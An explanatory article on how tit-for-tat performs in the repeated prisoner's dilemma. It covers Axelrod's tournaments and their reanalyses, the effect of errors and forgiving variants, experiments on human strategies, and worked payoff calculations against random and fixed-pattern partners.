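# Tit-for-Tat Against Random and Other Non-Strategic Partners

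## What is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and what makes a partner non-strategic?

Tit-for-tat is a rule for playing the same game many times with the same partner. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The rule became famous when it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and biologists, economists and psychologists have since used it as a model of reciprocity, the habit of answering help with help and harm with harm. The usual explanation of its success is that copying gives the partner a reason to cooperate, because defecting now brings a defection in the next round. But some partners can't respond to that incentive, such as a computer that picks its moves by something like a coin toss or a person who has stopped paying attention. The usual case for tit-for-tat doesn't apply against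 them, so playing it would need a different justification.

### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the prison story and the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a gentler example. Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and either cap rather than none. Each decides alone whether to give their cap to the other. If Rose gives Bill hers, he does best by keeping his as well. If she keeps hers, he still does best by keeping his, since otherwise he has none. The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap.

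Handing the cap over is cooperating, and keeping it is defecting. In numbers, with the player's points first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player receives T (5) for defecting alone, R (3) for joint cooperation, P (1) for joint defection and S (0) for cooperating alone. Axelrod used these values, and *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Molnar, Hammond and Fu, 2023) describes them as standard in much of the literature. Any other numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma.

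In a single round, defection is the better move because it earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The player does not need to predict the partner's move or know the partner's payoffs. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game a strategy is a plan for every round, and the plan can depend on what has happened so far. Two very simple plans ignore the past: an always-defect player defects in every round, and an always-cooperate player cooperates in every round. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger, since the player goes back to cooperating one round after the partner does. Here are five rounds of tit-for-tat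 against always defect, with C for cooperation, D for defection and the points in brackets:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C (0) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 4 |
| Always defect | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 9 |

The tit-for-tat player falls behind in round 1, and the gap then stays the same. Two tit-for-tat players would have scored 15 points each over the same five rounds, and two always-defect players would have scored 5 each.

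If both players know which round is the last, rational players defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure any later cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To avoid this, theorists usually make the length of the game random. After each round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability.

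Suppose δ is 0.9, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average, and the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns 3 points a round, or 30 on average. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 14 on average. Cooperating does at least as well as defecting against this partner when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half with the payoffs above.

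Against a partner who flips a coin to choose each move, defecting still gains a point or two in the current round, and it doesn't lower later payoffs because the coin tosses don't depend on earlier moves. The single-round argument for defecting therefore applies in every round, however long the game. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, unconditional defection would be the best strategy in a tournament where no other strategy took past moves into account.

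### Strategic and non-strategic behaviour

A non-strategic partner does not choose its moves by reasoning about the other player's aims or likely choices. The coin-flipping computer is the plainest example. The definition is hard to apply because reasoning cannot be seen from the outside. *ElementaryNet* (2025), a paper on predicting human play with neural networks, counts behaviour as strategic when a player forms beliefs about how others will act and picks the best response to those beliefs. Yet a rule that does not mention beliefs may be equivalent to one that depends on them.

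Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, define strategic behaviour by how it responds to payoffs rather than by what the player is thinking. They treat a player's behaviour as a function that takes in any game and returns a probability for each available move. To count as strategic, the behaviour must change in at least one case where only the other player's payoffs are altered, which never happens if the player ignores the other's incentives. It must also show a minimal concern for the player's own payoffs. If these change so that a move that was best whatever the other player did is now always beaten by some alternative, the behaviour must change in some way.

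Wright and Leyton-Brown contrast strategic rules with what they call elementary rules, which reduce each possible outcome to a single number before choosing a move. A cautious player who picks the move with the least bad worst case needs only their own payoff from each outcome, and a player who aims for the largest joint total needs only the sum of the payoffs. Strategic reasoning has to track the two players' payoffs separately, which a single number cannot do (a technical condition rules out encoding two numbers in the digits of one). Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that every rule with the minimal self-concern is either elementary or strategic, but never both.

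A player who defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma because defecting always pays more has considered only their own payoffs, so that choice alone doesn't show whether the player is strategic under this test. The test also doesn't depend on whether a player responds to earlier moves. Wright and Leyton-Brown consider games in which each player chooses once, but the same idea applies to repeated play. A computer running tit-for-tat would keep copying its partner even if someone doubled or reversed the partner's payoffs. It is therefore non-strategic by this standard, although every move it makes after the first depends on what the partner did.

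The term "non-strategic" can be confusing because a non-strategic partner still has a strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) wrote in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that an organism "does not need a brain to employ a strategy", and gave bacteria as an example. Economists also use "strategic" to describe a motive. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, by Reuben and Suetens, reports that the most common motive for cooperating in repeated games is strategic, meaning that people cooperate for the sake of future rounds. In that sense, someone who cooperates out of kindness when no further round can follow is non-strategic, even if they have thought carefully about the other person.

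Many economic models represent a player who does not think about others as one who chooses at random. In "level-k" models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, applied this scheme to 394 students, who chose one of ten strategies for each of 25 repeated games. In the first and last games, the students also reported which strategies they thought others would choose. In the first game, 187 students fell into groups whose typical beliefs gave the ten strategies almost equal odds, and by the last game the number had fallen to 113. Treating an unknown partner as roughly random therefore seems to be a common starting point that becomes less common with experience. The study also illustrates that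 a choice reveals little about the thinking behind it, since one student may choose always defect because they believe others pick at random, and another because they believe others will always defect.

### Responding and intending

Two questions about a partner are easy to run together. One is whether the partner's moves depend on the player's moves. The other is whether the partner intends anything by them, such as to help, to punish or to take advantage. All four combinations exist:

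| | Intends something by its moves | Intends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Responds to the player's moves** | A person who returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection | A computer programmed with tit-for-tat |
| **Does not respond** | A person who has decided in advance to ignore the other player | A coin-flipping computer |

For a player who wants only points, the rows matter and the columns do not. A person who plays strict tit-for-tat and a computer that runs it return exactly the same moves, so the same reply earns the most against both. The columns matter to a player who cares about what a move means, who might resent a defection from a person and shrug at the same defection from a machine. (Whoever programmed the machine presumably meant something by it, but the purpose is the programmer's.)

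People tend to forget that a non-strategic partner can still act intentionally. A person may ignore the other player and cooperate in every round on principle, or defect in every round out of greed. Wright and Leyton-Brown start from the contrast between strategic behaviour and behaviour that is "intentional but 'nonstrategic'".

### Measuring reciprocity

A partner's moves can show whether it responds to the player, but not what it intends. Let *c* be the partner's chance of cooperating after the player has cooperated, and *d* its chance of cooperating after the player has defected. The partner's responsiveness is *r* = *c* − *d*. Molnar and colleagues also call this responsiveness, while Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call it the degree of reciprocity.

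| Partner | *c* | *d* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat that lets half of all defections pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, cooperating half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random, cooperating 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Bully" | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The bully, an example from Molnar and colleagues, defects against those who cooperate and cooperates with those who defect. Grim trigger's *r* is 1 until the first defection and 0 afterward, because the player's moves no longer affect its own.

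A high rate of cooperation is therefore not evidence of reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin show that, over a long game, a partner with fixed *c* and *d* cooperates at the rate *d* + *r* × (the player's own rate). If the player cooperates in half the rounds, a tit-for-tat partner will also cooperate in half, while the random partner in the sixth row will cooperate in nine out of ten without reciprocating at all.

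An unbroken run of cooperation also doesn't show which strategy a partner is using. Against a player who never defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate all produce the same moves, and *d* remains unknown. These strategies can differ in their moves only after someone defects.

Human players do show it. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled 12 experiments with more than 1,900 participants and almost 145,000 decisions. These are the rates at which people cooperated in the second halves of the sessions, when they had some experience:

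| Own last move | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.971 | 0.327 | 0.644 |
| Defected | 0.376 | 0.039 | 0.337 |

In both rows, people cooperated more after their partner cooperated, which is conditional reciprocity in the plain sense. This is still far from tit-for-tat, which ignores the player's own last move and would make the two rows identical. In the data, a person's own last move matters nearly as much as the partner's. For this reason, Breitmoser's *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* calls a similar strategy "non-reciprocal". Under that strategy, a player who has just cooperated alone is exactly as likely to cooperate next as one who has just defected alone. The disagreement is mostly over what to call reciprocity. Breitmoser's comparison changes both players' last moves at once, and the two effects cancel. The last column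 shows the differences when only the partner's last move changes.

Those differences still average over different people. Backhaus and Breitmoser find three types in the data, which they label defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators, and the mix of types may differ between cells of the table. In an extreme case, unconditional cooperators might happen to play only with each other, and unconditional defectors likewise. Players would then always cooperate after a partner's cooperation and never after a partner's defection, so the pooled *r* would be 1 even though nobody was responding to anybody. An experimenter can rule this out by using a programmed partner and setting its moves. A partner that cooperates at random works well because every participant then meets both cooperation and defection, in proportions that the experimenter has chosen and the participant cannot influence.

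## How did tit-for-tat become the standard model of reciprocity?

Psychologists used tit-for-tat in laboratory experiments for years before Axelrod's tournaments made it famous. They wanted to know which strategies get other people to cooperate, while Axelrod wanted to know which strategy earns the most points. Tit-for-tat became the standard model in large part because it did well at both.

### Experiments before 1980

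Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published the best-known early experiments in their 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Pairs of people played the game many times in a row. Cooperation usually fell at first and rose again later, and most pairs ended up locked into either joint cooperation or joint defection, so the average cooperation rate described hardly any pair. Cooperation also depended heavily on the payoffs. It ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven versions of the game, according to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, a 2015 paper by Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman. It was lowest in a version where joint cooperation earned each player 1 point and a player who cooperated alone lost 50.

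Other experimenters replaced one of the two players with a programmed partner, and Stuart Oskamp reviewed the results in 1971. When the program always cooperated, roughly half of the participants cooperated in return and the other half exploited it throughout. Tit-for-tat drew more cooperation from participants than the other programs did, although participants almost never noticed that it was copying their previous move. In one series of experiments, however, tit-for-tat raised cooperation only if the program had first either cooperated or defected 30 times in a row.

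These studies revealed little about how closely a partner must copy. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found only a few that had varied this, and those used widely spaced values, such as copying every move against copying half of them. A partner that copies half of the moves and reverses the other half is no different from a coin toss, so the comparison was between full responsiveness and none. People cooperated more with the program that always copied.

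### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod thought that research on the prisoner's dilemma had not yet shown how to play it well. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the game to send in computer programs that would play it, and he received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. The program with the most points over all its games would win. In a single game, each program would get 600 points if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected.

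Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, the simplest program of the 14, and it won with an average of 504 points per game.

| Program | Average points per game |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 |
| Six other "nice" programs | 472 to 486 |
| Graaskamp | 401 |
| Downing | 391 |
| Four others | 282 to 328 |
| RANDOM | 276 |

The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that were never the first to defect. (Two of the eight did defect in the last two rounds, but Axelrod still counted them as nice.) When two nice programs played each other, they scored almost exactly 600 points each. Each of the eight played eight such games, including one against its own copy, and no other program could make up the difference.

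Axelrod traced the order within the top eight mostly to two programs that were not nice, Downing's and Graaskamp's, which he called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against each of them. Grim trigger, which the economist James Friedman had entered, scored 207 against Downing's program and 307 against Graaskamp's. Both strategies retaliate, but a grim-trigger player responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, while a tit-for-tat player can return to cooperation, which Axelrod called forgiveness.

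Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a game, because it defects only after the partner has defected and so can't collect the 5 points for defecting alone more often than the partner does. In the first tournament, it tied each opponent or finished up to 5 points behind. It still came first overall because most of its games went well for both players, while the programs that tried to take advantage of others did badly against each other. Joss's and Tullock's programs, for example, scored only 273 and 260 points in their game together.

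Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, even though he had sent entrants a detailed analysis of the first and everyone knew it was the program to beat. Only Anatol Rapoport submitted it. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) counts 62 entrants, and RANDOM brought the field to 63 programs. Some of the new entrants were readers of computer hobbyist magazines. This time nobody knew when a game would end, because the rules announced a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair, but his report lists only four. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) infers the fifth from the average, and the full set is 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds.

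Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's two wins to its combination of being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. By clear he meant that the other player can work out what tit-for-tat does and see that cooperating is the way to do well against it. Clarity only helps against a partner who can work this out or at least adjusts to what happens. Most entries adjusted in some way. RANDOM did not, but it accounted for only one game in 15 in the first tournament and about one in 63 in the second, so doing poorly against it had little effect on a program's total score.

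### The evolutionary argument

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and Hamilton applied the reasoning from a tournament of programs written by academics and hobbyists to natural selection. Hamilton was a biologist known for explaining why animals help their relatives, and reciprocity offered a way to explain help between unrelated animals. In this version, the payoffs stand for reproductive success, and a strategy that earns more than the others becomes more common in the next generation.

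Suppose that everyone in a population plays tit-for-tat and a few newcomers try something else. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that it is enough to check two kinds of newcomer: one who always defects, and one who alternates between defecting and cooperating. If neither of them does better than the natives, nobody does. These are their expected totals for a whole game against a tit-for-tat player, with Axelrod's payoffs and two values of the continuation probability δ:

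| Strategy against tit-for-tat | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 7.8 | 26.3 |

Against tit-for-tat, always defecting does no better than cooperating when δ is at least one half, the same condition as against grim trigger. Alternating between defection and cooperation does no better when δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds. So tit-for-tat deters both only when δ is at least two thirds. At 0.6, alternating still does better than cooperating, because tit-for-tat forgives the player after one round of punishment and the player can then defect again.

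A population of defectors is stable too, which raises the problem of how reciprocity could start. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses out in the first round of every game and never makes up the loss. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that newcomers may arrive in a cluster, for example as relatives living close together. When δ is 0.9, natives who always defect each earn 10 points from a game with each other. A tit-for-tat newcomer earns 9 from a game with a native and 30 from a game with another newcomer. The newcomers therefore do better than the natives once more than 1 in 21 (about 5%) of their games are with each other.

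Axelrod and Hamilton's stability claim was too strong. A player who always cooperates earns exactly as much among tit-for-tat players as they do, so unconditional cooperators can slowly become more common by chance. When there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no strategy without random moves is stable in the strict sense, because some combination of newcomers can always invade. Tit-for-tat is still stable in a weaker sense, because no single rare newcomer does better when δ is high enough.

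The idea spread anyway. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) credits the 1981 article with setting off "an avalanche of papers". Axelrod expanded the article into a book that has appeared in 11 languages, and scholars have cited the research tens of thousands of times, according to *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation*, a profile from the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. By then, tit-for-tat had become a general account of how cooperation can arise among selfish individuals, and it could be explained in one sentence.

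### Would tit-for-tat win again?

Tit-for-tat is famous largely because of two tournaments, both of which depended on Axelrod's choices of format, scoring and payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues tested the format using the first tournament's published scores, without rerunning the programs. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible splits, tit-for-tat reached the final in 42.1%, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and one by Stein and Rapoport won 24.8%.

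The reanalysis is less damaging to tit-for-tat than it looks. The two programs that overtook it are the two nice programs that defected in the last two rounds. Against tit-for-tat, a program that does this scores 600 points to tit-for-tat's 595, which is usually enough to win a final between nice programs, where everyone otherwise gets 600. In the published scores for the eight nice programs against each other, the best total is 4,794 and tit-for-tat's is 4,790. Defecting at the end also requires knowing when the game will end, which entrants to the second tournament did not know. The reanalysis does establish that tit-for-tat needed less cooperative programs in the field, since it gained its lead against them.

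Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored, as a sports league might, and tit-for-tat came last with no wins. The rankings by points and by wins were essentially unrelated, and in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs they were negatively correlated (−0.45). But ranking by wins removes the dilemma, because a player who only wants to finish ahead has no reason to value joint cooperation. Their point about payoffs is harder to dismiss. If cooperating alone lost a player 200 points and joint cooperation earned 1, a single defection would wipe out everything a tit-for-tat player had gained, and they suspect that tit-for-tat would no longer win. They did not test this, though they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

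Chance may also explain the result, since many of the programs made some of their moves at random and Axelrod ran the second tournament only once. Knight and colleagues recovered the original Fortran programs, changed only what was needed to run them on modern computers, and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and had the best average score, 2.878 points per round. A program by Otto Borufsen won about 31% of the runs and averaged 2.861, so with different random numbers it might have won Axelrod's tournament and become the most famous strategy in the field.

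The exercise also turned up an error in Danny Champion's program, which finished second in 1980 but dropped to twelfth this time. The code did not reset its count of the partner's cooperative moves between games. Knight and colleagues fixed the error but could not tell whether it had affected the original result. Most other changes in rank were small.

The mix of programs in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in 75% of moves, and many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat or resemble it. Knight and colleagues tried adding up to four newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies, in every possible combination. Tit-for-tat won about 85% of the line-ups with one newcomer, 61% of those with three and 75% of those with four. It did much worse when all 209 joined at once. Borufsen's program was then the best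 of the original entries, in 16th place out of 272, and most of the strategies above it had been produced by machine learning. Those strategies cooperated with each other but took advantage of weaker opponents, which tit-for-tat never does.

### What happens when someone makes a mistake

In Axelrod's tournaments a program that meant to cooperate always did. People and animals are less reliable. They misread what the other did, forget what happened last time or simply slip. Here is what happens when player A defects by accident in round 3, first between two tit-for-tat players and then between two players of a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift:

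| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, player A | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat, player B | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, player A | C | C | D (slip) | D | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, player B | C | C | C | D | C | C |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's last defection. This continues until one of them makes another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to joint defection. While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating.

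Mistakes do more damage over a long game between two tit-for-tat players. Suppose each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time. Each then cooperates with probability 0.99 after the partner cooperates and 0.01 after the partner defects. If both cooperate at the same long-run rate *x*, then *x* = 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*), so *x* = 1/2. Any error rate above zero, however small, gives the same result if the game is long enough. All four outcomes become equally common, and the players average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who flip coins to choose their moves.

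In the first tournament, Joss's program played tit-for-tat but defected at random about one time in ten after its partner had cooperated, in order to gain a few extra points. When it played against tit-for-tat, each defection provoked another until both sides were defecting nearly all the time. The final score was 230 to 225.

One repair is generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes after a defection. If it forgives each defection with probability one third, the echo lasts about three rounds on average. With 1% errors, two such players cooperate about 97% of the time. Under Axelrod's payoffs, a partner who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the following round if the player retaliates, so a player can forgive at most one third of defections without making defection profitable.

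*Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) defines win-stay, lose-shift as cooperating in the first round, then cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the previous round and defecting otherwise. A player therefore repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 points and switches after one that earned 1 or 0. After the slip in the table, player A, who earned 5 points, defects again, while player B, who earned none, switches to defection. Both then earn 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1993 that this strategy could outperform tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations with errors.

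Win-stay, lose-shift has a weakness that tit-for-tat lacks. Against a player who always defects, it keeps returning to cooperation and scores 0 and 1 in turn. The defector scores 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3 points, the same as joint cooperation would have given. With Axelrod's payoffs, the strategy therefore barely discourages defection.

Knight and colleagues added errors to the second tournament by reversing 1% of the moves. Overall cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped below tenth place. Borufsen's program, which was mostly tit-for-tat but could break out of joint defection and alternating defections, came tenth. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants would probably have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them. Still, it supports the idea that reciprocity in general can survive errors well even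 though the exact copying rule does not.

### Which strategies do people use?

The case for tit-for-tat so far comes from programs and equations, and people may behave differently. Experimenters can see people's moves but not the rules behind them, so they usually list candidate strategies and estimate what share of people use each one. The results depend heavily on which strategies are on the list. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) gives an example in which two research teams analysed the same experimental data. One estimated that 55% of participants played tit-for-tat, while the other, in Breitmoser's study, estimated that 90% played versions of semi-grim, the "non-reciprocal" strategy that responds the same way after cooperating alone as after defecting alone.

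Romero and Rosokha asked people directly for their strategies. Their main experiment, at Purdue University, had 124 participants who had passed a quiz on the rules. After each round, the game had a 0.95 probability of continuing. After playing some games normally, the participants set a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The computer then played according to these probabilities.

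Most of the strategies involved some randomness, but about 30% of the participants built exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect, and another 25% built something close to one of the three. Participants also moved toward these three as they gained experience. The most common kind of random strategy was a loose version of tit-for-tat. It cooperated after joint cooperation, defected after joint defection and randomized after the other two outcomes, with a higher chance of cooperating if the partner had cooperated. Nobody built semi-grim, yet it came out as one of the most popular strategies when Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's estimation method to their own participants' moves.

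This is good evidence against reading too much into the estimates, though writing down a rule may lead people to play more systematically than they otherwise would. Rossetti and Hilbe reach a similar conclusion from a wider review of experiments. They find that the theory of repeated games describes well the situations in which people cooperate, but has trouble predicting which strategies they use when the length of the game is uncertain. Tit-for-tat is one of a handful of strategies that people do choose. Always defect is another, so even in a game designed for reciprocity, some partners do not respond to what the other player does.

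## What does tit-for-tat earn against a partner who moves at random?

Against a partner who tosses a coin in every round, a tit-for-tat player earns 2.25 points a round on average, and a player who always defects earns 3. A short calculation gives both numbers, and the scores in Axelrod's first tournament match it closely. The same reasoning applies to partners who follow a fixed pattern or tend to repeat themselves. In one such case, copying a partner who cannot respond is the right choice, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

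### The calculation

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p* in every round, whatever has happened before. Cooperating then earns *p*R + (1 − *p*)S on average, and defecting earns *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. With Axelrod's payoffs, these averages are 3*p* and 1 + 4*p*.

The player may follow any rule, however elaborate. But no past move predicts the partner's next one, so no rule can arrange for the player's cooperation to fall in the rounds when the partner cooperates too. All that matters is how often the player cooperates overall. If that rate is *q*, the player's average per round is

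*q*(*p*R + (1 − *p*)S) + (1 − *q*)(*p*T + (1 − *p*)P).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the same expression for two players who randomize independently in a single round. With Axelrod's payoffs, it simplifies to 1 + 4*p* − *q*(1 + *p*). Each time the player cooperates, they score 1 + *p* fewer points on average than if they had defected, and they gain nothing later in return.

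A tit-for-tat player repeats the partner's moves one round late and so ends up cooperating as often as the partner does, which makes *q* equal to *p*. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, give a more general formula for any two players who each react only to the other's last move, and tit-for-tat against a random partner is a special case of it. Here is what three strategies earn per round against random partners of different kinds:

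| Partner's chance of cooperating | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.70 | 2.89 | 4.60 |

Tit-for-tat earns *p*(1 + *p*) points a round less than always defecting, so the difference is largest against the most cooperative partners. Against a partner who cooperates 10% of the time, the difference is only 0.11 points, because a tit-for-tat player rarely cooperates either. Against one who cooperates 90% of the time, it is 1.71 points, because the tit-for-tat player usually rewards the partner's cooperation, even though the partner would cooperate just as often without the reward.

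Wolfe and Plotkin use a simpler version of the dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses *c* and the partner gains a larger amount *b*. In a long game, each extra unit of cooperation loses the player *c* and earns back *b* times the partner's responsiveness. A random partner's responsiveness is zero, so tit-for-tat earns *cp* less per round than always defecting.

Against a coin-tosser, the general expression becomes 3 − 1.5*q*, where *q* is the share of rounds in which the player cooperates. A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates whenever the two players' last moves matched, which is half the time, and earns 2.25, the same as a tit-for-tat player. A generous tit-for-tat player who forgives one defection in three cooperates in two thirds of the rounds and earns 2. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, cooperates in three quarters of the rounds and earns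 1.875. Forgiveness helps two reciprocators recover from a mistake, but it lowers a player's score against a random partner, whose defections don't depend on what the player does.

### The RANDOM column

Axelrod's first tournament offers a check on these numbers, because every program played 200 rounds against RANDOM. Knight and colleagues point out that the programs themselves are lost and only Axelrod's published report survives, so nobody can rerun the games. But Rapoport and colleagues reprint the full table of scores, and for several programs the rule is simple enough to predict the result:

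| Program | Its points against RANDOM, predicted | Actual | RANDOM's points, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing (if it always defected) | 600 | 604 | 100 | 102 |
| Friedman (grim trigger) | 597 | 598 | 107 | 108 |
| Joss | 464 | 469 | 417 | 416 |
| RANDOM against its own copy | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Tit-for-tat | 449 | 441 | 452 | 442 |

Friedman's grim trigger cooperates until RANDOM first defects, which takes two rounds on average. Each of those rounds earns an average of 1.5 points less than defecting would, so grim trigger's expected score is 597, compared with 600 for always defecting. Joss's program copied RANDOM's defections and nine tenths of its cooperative moves, so it cooperated about 45% of the time. Tit-for-tat's predicted score is slightly below 200 × 2.25, or 450, because its first move is always cooperation. Its actual score was 8 points below the prediction,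 which is well within chance because the standard deviation of its total over one 200-round game is about 15 points.

Downing's program scored highest against RANDOM. Axelrod described it as estimating how likely the other player was to cooperate after the program cooperated and after it defected, then choosing whatever would score best in the long run. Against a partner that doesn't respond to the program's moves, that calculation leads it to defect.

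Tit-for-tat had the lowest score of all 15 programs against RANDOM. RANDOM did at least as well against its own copy, though in theory the two should score the same. Copying a random partner's moves gains nothing, because a player who ignored the partner and tossed a coin would cooperate just as often as tit-for-tat and earn just as much.

RANDOM scored far more against tit-for-tat than against the programs that stopped cooperating with it, earning 442 points against tit-for-tat and 102 against Downing's program. This fits an identity used in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2013), in which the difference between two players' average payoffs equals T − S times the difference between how often each cooperates while the other defects. Copying keeps those two frequencies almost equal, so tit-for-tat and its partner finish with almost the same score even when the partner moves at random.

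If tit-for-tat had scored 600 against RANDOM, its tournament average would have risen by about 11 points, from 504 to 515. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, the runner-up, scored 132 points more than tit-for-tat against RANDOM but finished 61 points behind it in total. One more copy of RANDOM in the field would therefore have put that program in first place.

Some later designers made their strategies defect against opponents that seemed random. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a player sometimes has to let a defection pass to settle into cooperation. With a reciprocator, later cooperation makes up for this small loss, but with an erratic opponent the losses keep coming. The paper presents omega tit-for-tat, a variant that switches to constant defection once the opponent has behaved randomly enough. Borufsen's program, tit-for-tat's closest rival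 in the reruns of the second tournament, contained a similar check. According to Knight and colleagues, it looked at the opponent's cooperation rate every 25 moves and began defecting if the opponent seemed random or defected a lot. Against RANDOM, tit-for-tat scores about 19 points less than constant defection over 25 rounds, and about 150 points less over all 200.

Omega tit-for-tat came third in the 272-strategy tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, and it was the only strategy in the top eight not produced by machine learning. The strategy has other features, so its randomness check can't fully explain this result, but the check evidently did not stop it from cooperating with partners who would cooperate back.

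### Partners who follow a fixed pattern

Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, call a strategy unconditional if it takes no account of either player's earlier moves. Moving at random is one such strategy, and always cooperate and always defect are its extreme cases, with *p* equal to 1 and 0. Against a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and defection earns 5. Against one who always defects, tit-for-tat earns just one point less than defection in total, because it stops cooperating after the first round. This is the only random partner against whom tit-for-tat is nearly a best reply.

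A partner who strictly alternates between cooperation and defection is perfectly predictable and still doesn't respond. These are the first six rounds against such a partner:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating partner | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C (3) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) |
| Always defect | D (5) | D (1) | D (5) | D (1) | D (5) | D (1) |

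Against a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting, the tit-for-tat player is out of step in every round after the first, receiving 0 and 5 in turn for an average of 2.5. Always defecting averages 3. A player who noticed the pattern could do the opposite of the partner's last move, and so cooperate exactly when the partner does. This player would earn 3 and 1 in turn, an average of only 2. The player predicts every move correctly but does worse, because cooperating with a cooperating partner earns 3 when defecting would earn 5.

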